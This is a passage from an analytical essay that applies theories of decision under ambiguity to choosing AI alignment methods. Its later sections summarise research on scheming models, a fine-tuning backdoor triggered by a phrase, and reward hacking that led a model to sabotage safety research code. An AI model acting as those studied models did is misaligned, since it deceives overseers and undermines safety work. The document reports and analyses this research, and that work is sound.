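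Putting weight on the worst case also doesn't rule out a method merely because someone has described a world in which it fails. With the restricted contaminations above, the evaluator chooses the hardened method for any ε between about 0.01 and 0.19, even though that method leads to catastrophe in world 3. They would reject it if world 3 were a larger share of what they feared, or if not deploying were worth more. Under the worst-case standard, they would reject it whenever world 3 was among the worlds considered.

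If the loss of humanity's future is infinitely bad, no gain could compensate for any chance of it, and any positive weight on the worst case would rule out a method that risks it. But an ordinary expected value calculation would also rule out that method if it gave the loss any positive probability. The result would therefore depend on the value placed on the outcome, not on ambiguity about the probabilities.

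## Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory of ambiguity aversion

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory concerns people who are cautious about ordinary stakes because they don't know the odds, whereas an infinite loss makes anyone cautious even when the odds are known. Its main theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of priors, which is the Gamma-maximin rule. A defender of the worst-case standard might hope to conclude from this that a reasonable evaluator has to be a pessimist.

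### Ellsberg's two urns

Gilboa and Schmeidler start from an experiment that Ellsberg proposed in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. A person picks an urn and a colour, draws a ball from that urn, and wins $100 if it is that colour. People often don't mind which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on the first urn than the second.

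No single prior fits these choices. Let *b* be the probability of drawing black from the unknown urn. Someone who prefers to bet on black in the known urn must think *b* is below 0.5. If they also prefer to bet on red in the known urn, they must think that 1 − *b* is below 0.5, and therefore that *b* is above 0.5.

Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the person knows too little about the unknown urn to form one prior, so the person considers several and values each bet by the prior that is worst for it. Suppose they consider every *b* from 0.4 to 0.6, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. A bet on black in the unknown urn is then worth 40, because *b* might be 0.4. A bet on red is also worth 40, because *b* might be 0.6. Either bet on the known urn is worth 50. The person doesn't believe that the unknown urn is stacked against any particular colour, since they use a different prior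 for each bet.

### The six axioms

In the theory, an option gives an outcome in each world, and the outcome can be a lottery with known odds. The mixture α*f* + (1 − α)*g* of two options *f* and *g* gives, in every world, the outcome of *f* with probability α and that of *g* with probability 1 − α. *f* ≿ *g* means that *f* is at least as good as *g*, *f* ≻ *g* that it is better, and *f* ∼ *g* that they are equally good. The axioms hold for all options and for every α strictly between 0 and 1, unless stated otherwise.

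1. **Weak order.** Either *f* ≿ *g* or *g* ≿ *f*, and if *f* ≿ *g* and *g* ≿ *h*, then *f* ≿ *h*.
2. **Certainty-independence.** If *h* has the same outcome in every world, then *f* ≻ *g* exactly when α*f* + (1 − α)*h* ≻ α*g* + (1 − α)*h*.
3. **Continuity.** If *f* ≻ *g* ≻ *h*, then some mixture of *f* and *h* is better than *g*, and some other mixture of them is worse than *g*.
4. **Monotonicity.** If the outcome of *f* is at least as good as that of *g* in every world, then *f* ≿ *g*.
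5. **Uncertainty aversion.** If *f* ∼ *g*, then α*f* + (1 − α)*g* ≿ *f*.
6. **Non-degeneracy.** Some option is better than some other option.

Certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion are the unusual axioms. Standard expected utility theory has a stronger independence axiom, in which *h* can be any option. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken it to allow for hedging, which means combining options so that one does well where the other does badly.

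Suppose the person tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in the unknown urn. Their chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so the toss raises the value of the bet from 40 to 50. Full independence rules out this increase. It requires the bets on black and red, which are equally good, to stay equally good when each is mixed half and half with the bet on red. But the first mixture is the coin toss, worth 50, and the second is the bet on red, worth 40.

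A constant outcome can't hedge anything, because it is the same whatever the urn contains. If the person mixes each bet half and half with a sure $20, the mixture is worth 30 for the unknown urn and 35 for the known urn. The person still prefers the known urn, as certainty-independence requires.

### The theorem

Preferences satisfy the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function *u* and a non-empty, closed and convex set of priors, Γ, such that

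*f* ≿ *g* exactly when min over π in Γ of E_π(*u*(*f*)) ≥ min over π in Γ of E_π(*u*(*g*)).

A convex set contains every mixture of any two of its members, and a closed set contains its boundary. With only two worlds, Γ is a range of values for *p*, the probability of world 2, and the range includes its endpoints. Adding the sixth axiom makes Γ unique.

The hard part of the proof is getting from the axioms to the set:

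1. Among options that have the same outcome in every world, only known odds matter. Certainty-independence amounts to full independence there, so the classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern supplies *u*.
2. Every option is exactly as good as some constant option, whose utility serves as the option's value.
3. By certainty-independence, adding 10 to an option's utility in every world adds 10 to its value, and doubling every utility doubles its value. By uncertainty aversion, a half-and-half mixture of two options is worth at least the average of their values.
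4. The value is therefore like a domed surface, which is the lower edge of all the flat planes that touch it from above. Each plane corresponds to a prior, and Γ collects those priors.

*Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors* (Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, 2000) derives the same rule without building lotteries with known odds into the options. It describes uncertainty aversion as a preference for smoothing utility across worlds, because smoothing leaves a person less exposed to doubts about each world's probability.

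### From the theorem to the worst-case standard

An argument from the theorem to the worst-case standard would have to go roughly as follows:

1. A reasonable evaluator's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. The evaluator therefore ranks methods by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors.
3. That set contains every distribution over the data-consistent worlds.
4. The evaluator therefore ranks methods by their worst world.
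5. The evaluator therefore rejects any method that fails in some data-consistent world.

**The axioms don't require pessimism.** Someone who maximizes expected value satisfies all six, and their Γ contains a single prior. They satisfy uncertainty aversion because they regard a mixture of two equally good options as just as good as either, and the axiom only requires that it be no worse. To require pessimism, one would have to add the assumption that the evaluator strictly prefers some hedge.

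Even the weak form of the axiom is open to dispute. In *Boolean Representations of Preferences under Ambiguity*, Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2019) keep Gilboa and Schmeidler's other axioms but drop this one. In their rule, an optimistic side of the person first chooses one set of priors from a collection, and a pessimistic side then chooses the worst prior in that set. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is the case in which the collection contains only one set. Frick and colleagues mention experiments in which people tend to avoid ambiguity when the odds are moderate but seek it when the odds are small.

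The set of priors comes from the evaluator's preferences, not from data. Suppose an evaluator says that a bet paying 1 in world 2 and nothing in world 1 is as good as a sure 0.1, and that the reverse bet is as good as a sure 0.7. Their lowest probability is then 0.1 for world 2 and 0.7 for world 1, so their range for *p*, the probability of world 2, is 0.1 to 0.3. A colleague who has read the same experiments might value both bets at 0, which gives a range from 0 to 1. Both satisfy the axioms, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one range to the other.

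Gilboa and Schmeidler also suggest interpreting Γ as the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, which they think helps explain Wald's maximin rule. But an evaluator needs some other reason to adopt that interpretation.

**Only the largest set gives Wald's rule.** Here are the lowest expected values in the first version of the evaluator's table, for three ranges of *p*:

| Range of *p* | A: ordinary method | B: hardened method | C: do not deploy |
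|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | **70** | 65 | 50 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 50 | **55** | 50 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 30 | **50** |

All three evaluators follow Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, but each chooses a different option. In this table, any range that extends above 0.6 is enough to select C. But the rule agrees with Wald's in every possible table only if Γ includes, for each world, the prior that puts all the probability on that world. Since Γ is convex, it then includes every other prior too.

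**A ranking isn't a veto.** Take the catastrophic table with world 3 added, where option B also scores −1000. Suppose Γ allows a probability of up to 0.3 for world 2 and up to 0.01 for world 3. The lowest expected value of B is then

0.69 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.01 × (−1000) ≈ 54,

which is better than 50 for not deploying. So, as with the contamination formula, the evaluator chooses a method that the worst-case standard rejects.

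Some people might want the veto because they think no chance of catastrophe is acceptable, however small. This view violates the continuity axiom. Suppose a method has a known probability *q* of yielding −1000 and otherwise yields 80. By continuity, it must be better than a sure 50 for some small enough *q*, and with these utilities it is better whenever *q* is below about 2.8 per cent. Someone who would refuse it in favour of the sure 50 at every positive *q* therefore can't appeal to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem.

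### Whether it is rational to do without a prior

The theorem could still help the pessimist if it were at least reasonable to use a wide range of priors. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that it sometimes is. They imagine seeing a poster for a lecture on "Cydophines and Abordites" without knowing what either word means. A Bayesian must assign a probability to the claim that all cydophines are abordites. They must also assign one to the claim that all abordites are cydophines, and to the claim that nothing is both, so a half is not clearly a neutral choice for the first. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler think it irrational to pick such a number arbitrarily and then insist that it is the probability.

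Savage's axioms don't prevent this, because they only require a person's choices to be consistent. Someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy the axioms for life, since no evidence will raise the zero probability they give to its being harmful. Gilboa and colleagues think that rational beliefs must also fit the evidence, and ideally be based on it.

Their more practical example is a health official who must decide whether to give newborn babies a vaccine. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and may cause others, with unknown probabilities. The official will have to face bereaved parents either way, and could hardly tell them that the decision came from an arbitrary prior. Gilboa and colleagues say the official could instead fall back on a default, such as the profession's common practice, or use a cautious rule, such as judging by the worst case. They don't claim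 that either is perfectly rational, and admit that the worst-case rule violates one of Savage's axioms that "appears eminently rational".

This is a good argument against making up a value for *p*, but it doesn't favour the widest possible range. If beliefs should rest on evidence, so should ranges, and the experiments on how training generalises provide some evidence. An evaluator who ignores that evidence and uses the range from 0 to 1 also fails to fit their beliefs to what they know.

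Gilboa and colleagues also argue that Savage's axioms are most convincing when the worlds arise naturally and people can eventually find out which one is true, as when someone draws a ball from an urn. But in a practical decision, each world has to specify what every option would lead to, and a person takes only one option. This applies to the evaluator's table, because an evaluator who decides not to deploy may never learn whether ordinary training would have produced the human simulator. Gilboa and colleagues think that when worlds are constructed this way, violating an axiom may be less irrational than inventing a prior and taking it seriously.

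Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue instead that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can change them, as with a used car or a horse race. Caution makes sense there, but people carry the habit over to urns that nobody is manipulating.

As evidence they cite a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy, in which about 80 per cent of subjects avoided ambiguity. Of the subjects who could correctly combine the probabilities of a two-stage lottery, 96 per cent were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 per cent of those who couldn't were averse to it. However, *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, by Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, reports two further experiments with subjects of differing sophistication. The more sophisticated subjects were still averse to ambiguity, but their aversion was no longer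 strongly linked to how they handled two-stage lotteries. It therefore seems unlikely that the choices result only from bad arithmetic, though sophisticated people can be wrong too.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's distinction is useful regardless of who is right about the urns. If a developer chooses which test results to show, the evaluator should be suspicious and can raise *p* to reflect this. That is ordinary reasoning about another person's motives and needs no special attitude to ambiguity.

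In their later *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) grant that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable. Their main objection to ambiguity aversion is that it leads to absurd behaviour when new information arrives.

### How new information upsets cautious plans

They use another of Ellsberg's experiments. An urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A person draws one ball, and each bet pays 10 if it wins.

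| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 0 | 0 | **3.33** |
| Red | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | **6.67** |

A cautious person prefers a bet on "black" to one on "red", and a bet on "red or yellow" to one on "black or yellow". These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a world where two options have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. The two bets in each pair pay the same amount if the ball is yellow, and the pairs differ only in what that amount is.

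Suppose the person has chosen "red or yellow" and then learns that the ball isn't yellow. They update every prior by Bayes' rule, so the probability of red now lies anywhere between 0 and 2/3, and the probability of black between 1/3 and 1. Betting on black is worth 3.33 and betting on red is worth 0, so they want to switch to black. No other updating rule that relies only on the facts avoids this problem entirely, because once yellow is ruled out, both pairs offer the same choice between black and red, but the person had planned to choose differently in each.

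Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe what can go wrong:

- **Being caught out.** A person who doesn't foresee the switch may pay a small fee for a plan that ends in "red or yellow". They then switch and end up with "black or yellow" minus the fee, when they could have had "black or yellow" for nothing.
- **Refusing information.** A person who does foresee it would rather not find out whether the ball is yellow. Keeping "red or yellow" is worth 6.67 to them and switching is worth 3.33, so they would pay up to 3.33 to stay ignorant.
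- **Honouring sunk costs.** A person may force themselves to stick to their plan. Suppose yellow pays nothing at first, but for a fee of 3 they can make it pay 10. If they pay, their best plan is to bet on red, and if they don't, it is to bet on black. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, they face the same bets with the same information either way, yet they choose red only because they have already spent 3.

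### An audit worth paying to avoid

In the urn example, the information at least rules something out. But sometimes a cautious person becomes less certain no matter what they learn, which statisticians call dilation. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) describe it as a uniform loss of precision and point out that it conflicts with a well-known Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

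Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, hides it, and draws a ball from Ellsberg's unknown urn. Another person holds a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads, and may swap it for $45. The ticket is worth $50, so they keep it. A friend then offers to tell them whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads and black or tails and red.

If *b* is the probability of black, the probability of a match is 0.5*b* + 0.5(1 − *b*) = 0.5, and the probability of heads given a match is

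0.5*b* / 0.5 = *b*.

The probability of heads given no match is 1 − *b*. If *b* can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the probability of heads, whichever answer the friend gives. The ticket's lowest expected value then drops to $0, so the person takes the $45. They can foresee this, so they would pay up to $5 not to hear the answer.

An evaluator of alignment methods could face the same problem. Suppose that good evidence fixes *p* at 0.3. In the first version of the table, option A is then worth 70, B 65 and C 50. A free audit can detect whether the reporter consults an internal model of a human viewer. The meaning of this depends on a trait of the AI that nobody has measured:

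- In a **plain** model, the human simulator consults the viewer model to decide what to answer, and the direct translator ignores it.
- In a **polished** model, the direct translator consults the viewer model to phrase its answers clearly. The human simulator has learned the viewer's beliefs so thoroughly that it no longer needs to consult it.

Let *q* be the probability that the model is plain, whichever world is true. If the audit detects the activity, then by Bayes' rule

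*P*(world 2 | activity) = 0.3*q* / (0.3*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*)).

This is 0 if *q* is 0 and 1 if *q* is 1. If the audit detects nothing, *q* and 1 − *q* swap places in the formula, so the range is again 0 to 1. An evaluator who judges by the worst prior will choose C after either result. Before the audit, they value this at 50 and going ahead with A at 70, so they would give up as much as 20 to cancel the audit.

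A less extreme range for *q* has a similar effect. If *q* lies between 0.3 and 0.7, then *p* lies between about 0.16 and 0.5 after either result, and the evaluator switches from A to B. They would still pay up to 5 to avoid the audit. A large sample does not always help either. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that dilation can persist as data accumulate in certain robust Bayesian models.

### Committing to a plan

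Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the person refuses the information because they want to carry out their original plan and know that learning more will lead them to abandon it, not because they are averse to information. They are weighing the value of information against the value of commitment. If they could commit to a complete plan, free information would never hurt, because one available plan is to ignore it.

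Siniscalchi thinks that a theory of ambiguity can have any two of three attractive features, but not all three. The features are allowing for every attitude to ambiguity, letting later choices depend only on what may still happen, and having people carry out their original plans. Expected utility has only the last two. Siniscalchi thinks that which feature to give up is a matter of taste, and that Al-Najjar and Weinstein have stated their own preference.

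Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected a comparison with smokers who throw away their cigarettes. They argue that a smoker can't reason the craving away, but people invent their own models of uncertainty and can change a model that makes them avoid evidence. Siniscalchi answers that if someone still has these preferences after careful reflection, a theorist should accept them.

An evaluator could commit to a plan fairly easily, for instance by publishing before the audit what they will do after each result. In the example, the plan to use option A whatever the audit finds is worth 70, so running the audit does no harm. But the plan might be hard to keep, because a board that had promised to deploy would have to do so even after detecting activity that, for all it knew, proved the reporter dishonest. An evaluator who thinks this would be reckless has reason to doubt the set of priors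 that made the plan look best.

Another approach is to weaken the rule. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2022) favours decision theories that permit people to avoid free evidence over those that require them to. E-admissibility seems only to permit it. After the audit, A is still the best option under some prior in the range, so the evaluator may look at the result and still choose A.

### Changing the set of priors

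The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider avoid reversals by restricting which sets of priors a person may use. For every message that might arrive, the set must let the person combine one prior's probability of the message with another prior's conditional probabilities after it. A person who uses such a set, called rectangular or recursive, ranks plans the same way before and after the message.

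The set in the three-colour example doesn't have this property. One of its priors gives black, red and yellow the probabilities 1/3, 0 and 2/3, so the probability of "not yellow" is 1/3. Another gives them 1/3, 2/3 and 0, so the probability of black given "not yellow" is 1/3. Multiplying these two probabilities gives black a probability of 1/9, but every prior in the set gives it 1/3, because 30 of the 90 balls are black.

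If the person adds the missing priors, the lowest expected value of "red or yellow" drops to 0, because the enlarged set includes a prior on which the ball is certain to be black. They then prefer "black or yellow" from the start, so their preference doesn't reverse, but they no longer make one of the choices that the theory was meant to explain.

In the audit example, a recursive set would combine the prior on which activity means dishonesty with the prior on which silence means dishonesty. World 2 then has probability 1 whatever the audit finds, and the opposite combination gives it probability 0. The evaluator therefore starts with the full range for *p* and chooses C with or without the audit. They no longer have a reason to avoid the audit, but only because they have discarded the evidence that *p* was 0.3. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should guide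 people's choices whatever information they get, instead of excluding the awkward cases.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff propose a different remedy, which is to drop the priors that would make the person abandon the original plan when the information arrives. In the sunk-cost example, this means ignoring every prior that gives red a probability below 1/6, but only if the person has paid the fee. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find it strange that two people with the same information should hold different beliefs because one of them paid the fee.

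It sounds more reasonable to drop priors that fit the data badly. In the strictest version, maximum-likelihood updating, the person keeps only the priors that gave the highest probability to what happened. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, they keep only the prior on which there were no yellow balls. Red is now twice as probable as black, so someone who had chosen "red or yellow" can stick to red. But someone who had chosen "black" over "red" now wants to switch to red.

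This rule has an alarming effect in the audit, because it makes the evaluator certain that the reporter is honest whatever the result. Activity is most probable if the model is polished, because the direct translator, which has a probability of 0.7, would then cause it. An evaluator who sees activity therefore keeps only the prior on which the model is certainly polished, and concludes that the reporter is honest. Silence is most probable if the model is plain, and the same reasoning applies. A gentler version, which keeps every prior whose likelihood is at least 80 per cent of the highest, puts *p* between 0 and about 0.19 after either result. Since *p* began at 0.3, the evaluator still becomes more confident that the reporter is honest.

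It would be better to find out what the audit's results mean. Researchers could run it on models deliberately trained to be honest or dishonest and see when the activity appears. If this showed that *q* was 0.9, the evaluator could deploy the ordinary method if the audit found no activity and decline to deploy if it did. That plan has an expected value of 80, compared with 70 without the audit. It assumes that the trait works the same way in the test models as in the real one, which would need separate evidence.

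### Softer forms of caution

Two later models replace the sharp minimum with something more gradual. Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced variational preferences in 2006. The person still looks for the worst prior, but each prior π carries a penalty *c*(π), which is larger for less plausible priors. The value of an option is

min over π of [E_π(*u*(*f*)) + *c*(π)].

If the penalty is zero inside Γ and infinite outside it, this is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Suppose instead that the evaluator's best guess for *p* is 0.1 and the penalty is 250(*p* − 0.1)². For option A, the sum of expected value and penalty is lowest at *p* = 0.3, where it is 70 + 10 = 80. For B, it is lowest at *p* = 0.2, where it is 70 + 2.5 = 72.5. C is worth 50, so the evaluator chooses A.

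If every payoff were ten times as large and the penalty stayed the same, the worst combination for both A and B would be at *p* = 1. The values would be 202.5 for A, 502.5 for B and 500 for C, so the evaluator would choose B. In this model the evaluator becomes more cautious as the stakes grow, whereas under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule multiplying every payoff by ten would not change the choice.

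Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth ambiguity model in 2005. The person gives each prior a weight, μ(π), and calculates

Σ μ(π) φ(E_π(*u*(*f*))),

where φ is an increasing function that flattens out, so that a drop in expected utility counts for more than an equal rise. Suppose the evaluator gives equal weight to *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5. The expected values are then 90 or 50 for A, 75 or 55 for B, and 50 for C. Judging by the lower figure would select B.

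| φ(*x*) | A: ordinary method | B: hardened method | C: do not deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (no aversion) | **70** | 65 | 50 |
| √*x* (mild aversion) | **68.5** | 64.6 | 50 |
| −*e*^(−*x*/10) (strong aversion) | 57 | **61** | 50 |

The figures are the sure payoffs the evaluator would regard as equally good. They approach the minimum as φ curves more sharply. A remote prior usually has little effect in this model because its weight is small, but a catastrophe can still dominate the calculation if φ curves sharply enough.

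Al-Najjar and Weinstein think their objections about new information apply to both models, since both allow Ellsberg's choices. The smooth model also requires weights on the priors, which some pessimists cannot supply. An evaluator who can supply them can average the priors into a single probability for world 2, here 0.3, and so can no longer justify caution by saying they have no such probability.

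## The objection from priors about training

Critics of the worst-case standard think that the evaluator can supply such a probability, because people already know a fair amount about what training produces. Their objection runs as follows:

1. People know something about which models training tends to find.
2. That knowledge supports at least rough probabilities for the worlds in the table.
3. An evaluator who maximizes expected value uses those probabilities, and one who follows maximin discards them.
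4. Discarding relevant information makes decisions worse.
5. Maximin therefore does worse than expected value.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the knowledge in step 1 is good enough for step 2. But step 5 also needs care because "worse" can mean two things.

### Two senses of "dominated"

One option strictly dominates another if it is better in every world. Maximin satisfies Milnor's domination condition, so it never selects a strictly dominated option. In the first version of the table, maximin selects C, which scores 50 points lower than the ordinary method, A, in world 1 but 50 points higher in world 2.

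C is worse than A only on average, and only under some priors. If the probability of world 2 is 0.1, A is worth 90 and C is worth 50, so choosing C gives up 40 points. If that probability is 0.7, A is worth 30, so choosing C gains 20 points.

The objection that a rule is worse on average is also only as strong as the prior used to compute the average. Maximizing expected value means picking the option with the highest average under a prior, so any rule that ever picks a different option scores lower by that prior. Someone certain that human simulators are impossible could prove in the same way that every cautious rule is a mistake.

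Repeating the choice would strengthen the case for A if the decisions were independent. Suppose an evaluator faces 100 choices like this one, and world 2 is the true world in about ten of them. Choosing A every time yields about 9,000 points, against 5,000 for C, so hardly anyone would defend maximin. But developers use much the same training process each time, so if it yields human simulators once, it may do so in all 100 cases. If all the cases turn out the same way, choosing A every time yields 10,000 points with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1. The average is still 9,000, but the evaluator can no longer count on getting close to that.

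### Gradient descent and real opponents

Maximin makes most sense against an opponent who sees the choice and responds to it. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that a misaligned AI is such an opponent and the training algorithm is not. Shlegeris considers rare models that could get through training and then do great harm. Since gradient descent "isn't trying to kill you", Shlegeris writes, "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all". If half the policies that gradient descent might find were aligned, people would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving.

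By contrast, if ten clever people check a misaligned trained AI's proposed actions for hidden dangers, the AI will probably find a dangerous action that they miss. It is looking for devastating actions, so it is no reassurance that they make up only a small share of the actions it could take.

To illustrate how much this matters, suppose there are 1,000 candidates, ten of which are harmful in ways nobody would notice, and safety work then removes nine of those ten.

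| What picks the candidate | Chance of harm before | Chance of harm after |
|---|---|---|
| A process that is indifferent to harm | 1% | about 0.1% |
| An opponent that wants to do harm | 100% | 100% |

When the candidates are models that training might produce, the top row is closer to the truth, and removing nine bad models out of ten is very valuable. When the candidates are actions open to a misaligned AI, the bottom row applies, and removing nine bad actions out of ten achieves almost nothing. The worst-case standard applies the bottom row to both situations. Shlegeris admits to confusing the two until shortly before writing the essay.

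The top row makes gradient descent look somewhat better than it is, because gradient descent favours whichever model scores best, and that can be the human simulator if the labels contain mistakes. In that respect training does select for models that exploit weaknesses in the labels, though not with the aim of doing harm.

An opponent can also appear before training ends. Shlegeris points out that a model can subvert the training process only if it is instantiated. A misaligned model that exists halfway through training can do this, for instance by behaving well so that later updates leave its goals alone. Once such a model exists, worst-case reasoning about its behaviour is appropriate, but whether training ever reaches one still depends on how common such models are.

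### Counting the models that fit

One way to estimate how common misaligned policies are is to count them. Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that "there are more paths to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment". Shlegeris reads them as claiming only that most of the policies training can find are misaligned, so it will probably find one, and not that training favors misaligned policies. This is an argument from a pessimistic prior, and an evaluator who accepted it could refuse to deploy without appealing to maximin.

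Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the argument in more detail. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score highly, whereas almost any long-term goal would give a schemer a reason to score highly. So there seem to be many more schemers than non-schemers among the possible models that do well. Carlsmith does not assume that training is equally likely to find each of these models, and concludes only that scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

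Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise at all. A small case shows what they mean. Suppose a network has to learn a yes-or-no rule about seven switches, each on or off. There are 128 possible settings of the switches, and the network trains on 64 of them. The number of rules that fit all 64 examples is

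2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹,

and only one of these is right about every remaining setting. Someone who counted the rules equally would expect the network to do no better than chance on the other 64. In practice, networks often learn simple rules well from partial data. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting gives no reason to expect schemers, and put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

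The objection is right that counting every rule equally is a bad guide to what training finds. But ordinary generalisation works because networks happen to have an inductive bias towards the right sort of rule, and it doesn't follow that they have a bias towards honesty. Neural networks have also succeeded mostly on new examples that resemble their training examples, and the human simulator does well on those too.

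### Weighing models instead of counting them

A better estimate would weight each candidate by how readily training finds it. Chris Mingard and colleagues tried to measure this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), where SGD is stochastic gradient descent. They start with a network whose parameters someone has set at random. Let *P*(*f*) be the probability that it computes the function *f*. If one discards every random network that gets a training example in the set *S* wrong, the probability of *f* among those that remain is

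*P*(*f* | *S*) = *P*(*f*) / *P*(*S*),

for any *f* that fits *S*, where *P*(*S*) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. This is what a Bayesian would believe after seeing *S*, with *P*(*f*) as the prior.

Mingard and colleagues compared these probabilities with how often gradient descent arrived at each function when they trained a network many times from different starting points. They used small image and text tasks and identified each function by the labels it gave to a small set of test examples. The probabilities and frequencies matched closely, and training settings such as batch size had only a secondary effect.

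If this held for the reporter, the odds of getting the direct translator rather than the human simulator would be close to the ratio of their *P*(*f*) values. More data of the same kind would not change that ratio, but researchers could study it as a property of networks, which is a better basis for a prior than anyone's temperament.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and other colleagues studied yes-or-no rules like the one about switches. They found that networks are biased towards simple functions, strongly enough to cancel the growth in the number of functions as complexity rises. About 2^*K* functions take *K* bits to describe. If each has a probability of about 2^−*K*, their total probability is about the same at every level of complexity.

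This affects the counting argument. Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify a schemer's goal, so there are about a million possible goals. If each extra bit halves the probability, each of the million schemers has about a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have, and their numbers give them no advantage. Whether schemers are more probable than honest models then depends on whether the machinery that all schemers share (having some long-term goal and working out that good behaviour serves it) takes fewer bits to specify than whatever an honest model needs in its place. Nobody has measured either in a large model.

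Simplicity may not favour honesty in the SmartVault either. The direct translator has to connect the predictor's internal representation of the room to human concepts, which could be very complicated if that representation uses unfamiliar terms. The human simulator needs a model of what people believe, and a predictor trained on human data may already contain one. But the direct translator doesn't have to work out what a viewer would conclude from the video.

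Other researchers doubt that random sampling approximates gradient descent well enough. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein, in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), compared trained networks with random ones that also fitted a small training set perfectly. Wider networks generalised better when trained by gradient descent but not when sampled at random, so Peleg and Hein attribute the improvement to gradient descent. With deeper networks, the two methods behaved alike. The prior therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the architecture, even in networks small enough to sample at random.

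### How training data shapes behaviour

Experiments on language models measure the tendencies directly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only what the training text contained about AI. They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which AIs faced high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

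The researchers then asked each model what it would do, as an AI assistant, in scenarios that offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The misaligned action always had some appeal, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of these scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and no synthetic document covered them.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
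|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same further training for safety and helpfulness. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose initial training included documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the initial training achieved most of the benefit.

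These are large effects, and a developer could use them to lower the probability of a bad model. But a model's score before the further training can be a poor guide to its score afterwards. The model with added stories of misaligned AI was the worst of the four before that training, yet afterwards it made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target later.

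Narrower training has produced surprises of the opposite kind. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not disclose them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and some of these praised AIs ruling over humans. Training on the same code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that behaved this way only if a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, so tests without the phrase would have missed the problem.

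Anthropic found something similar in more realistic training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also tried to sabotage safety research code in 12 per cent of the trials that tested for this. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely removed the wider misbehaviour, though it kept cheating.

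The evidence therefore supports step 1 of the objection, since training has tendencies, some of which researchers can measure and change. The evidence gives less support to a precise figure for world 2. Small changes in data or wording moved the results by tens of percentage points, so a frequency measured in one training process may be far off for another. In most of these tests, people also knew which answer was right. A human simulator could choose the aligned action every time in them and still deceive the SmartVault's owner about a theft that no person could detect.

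### A developer's argument from priors

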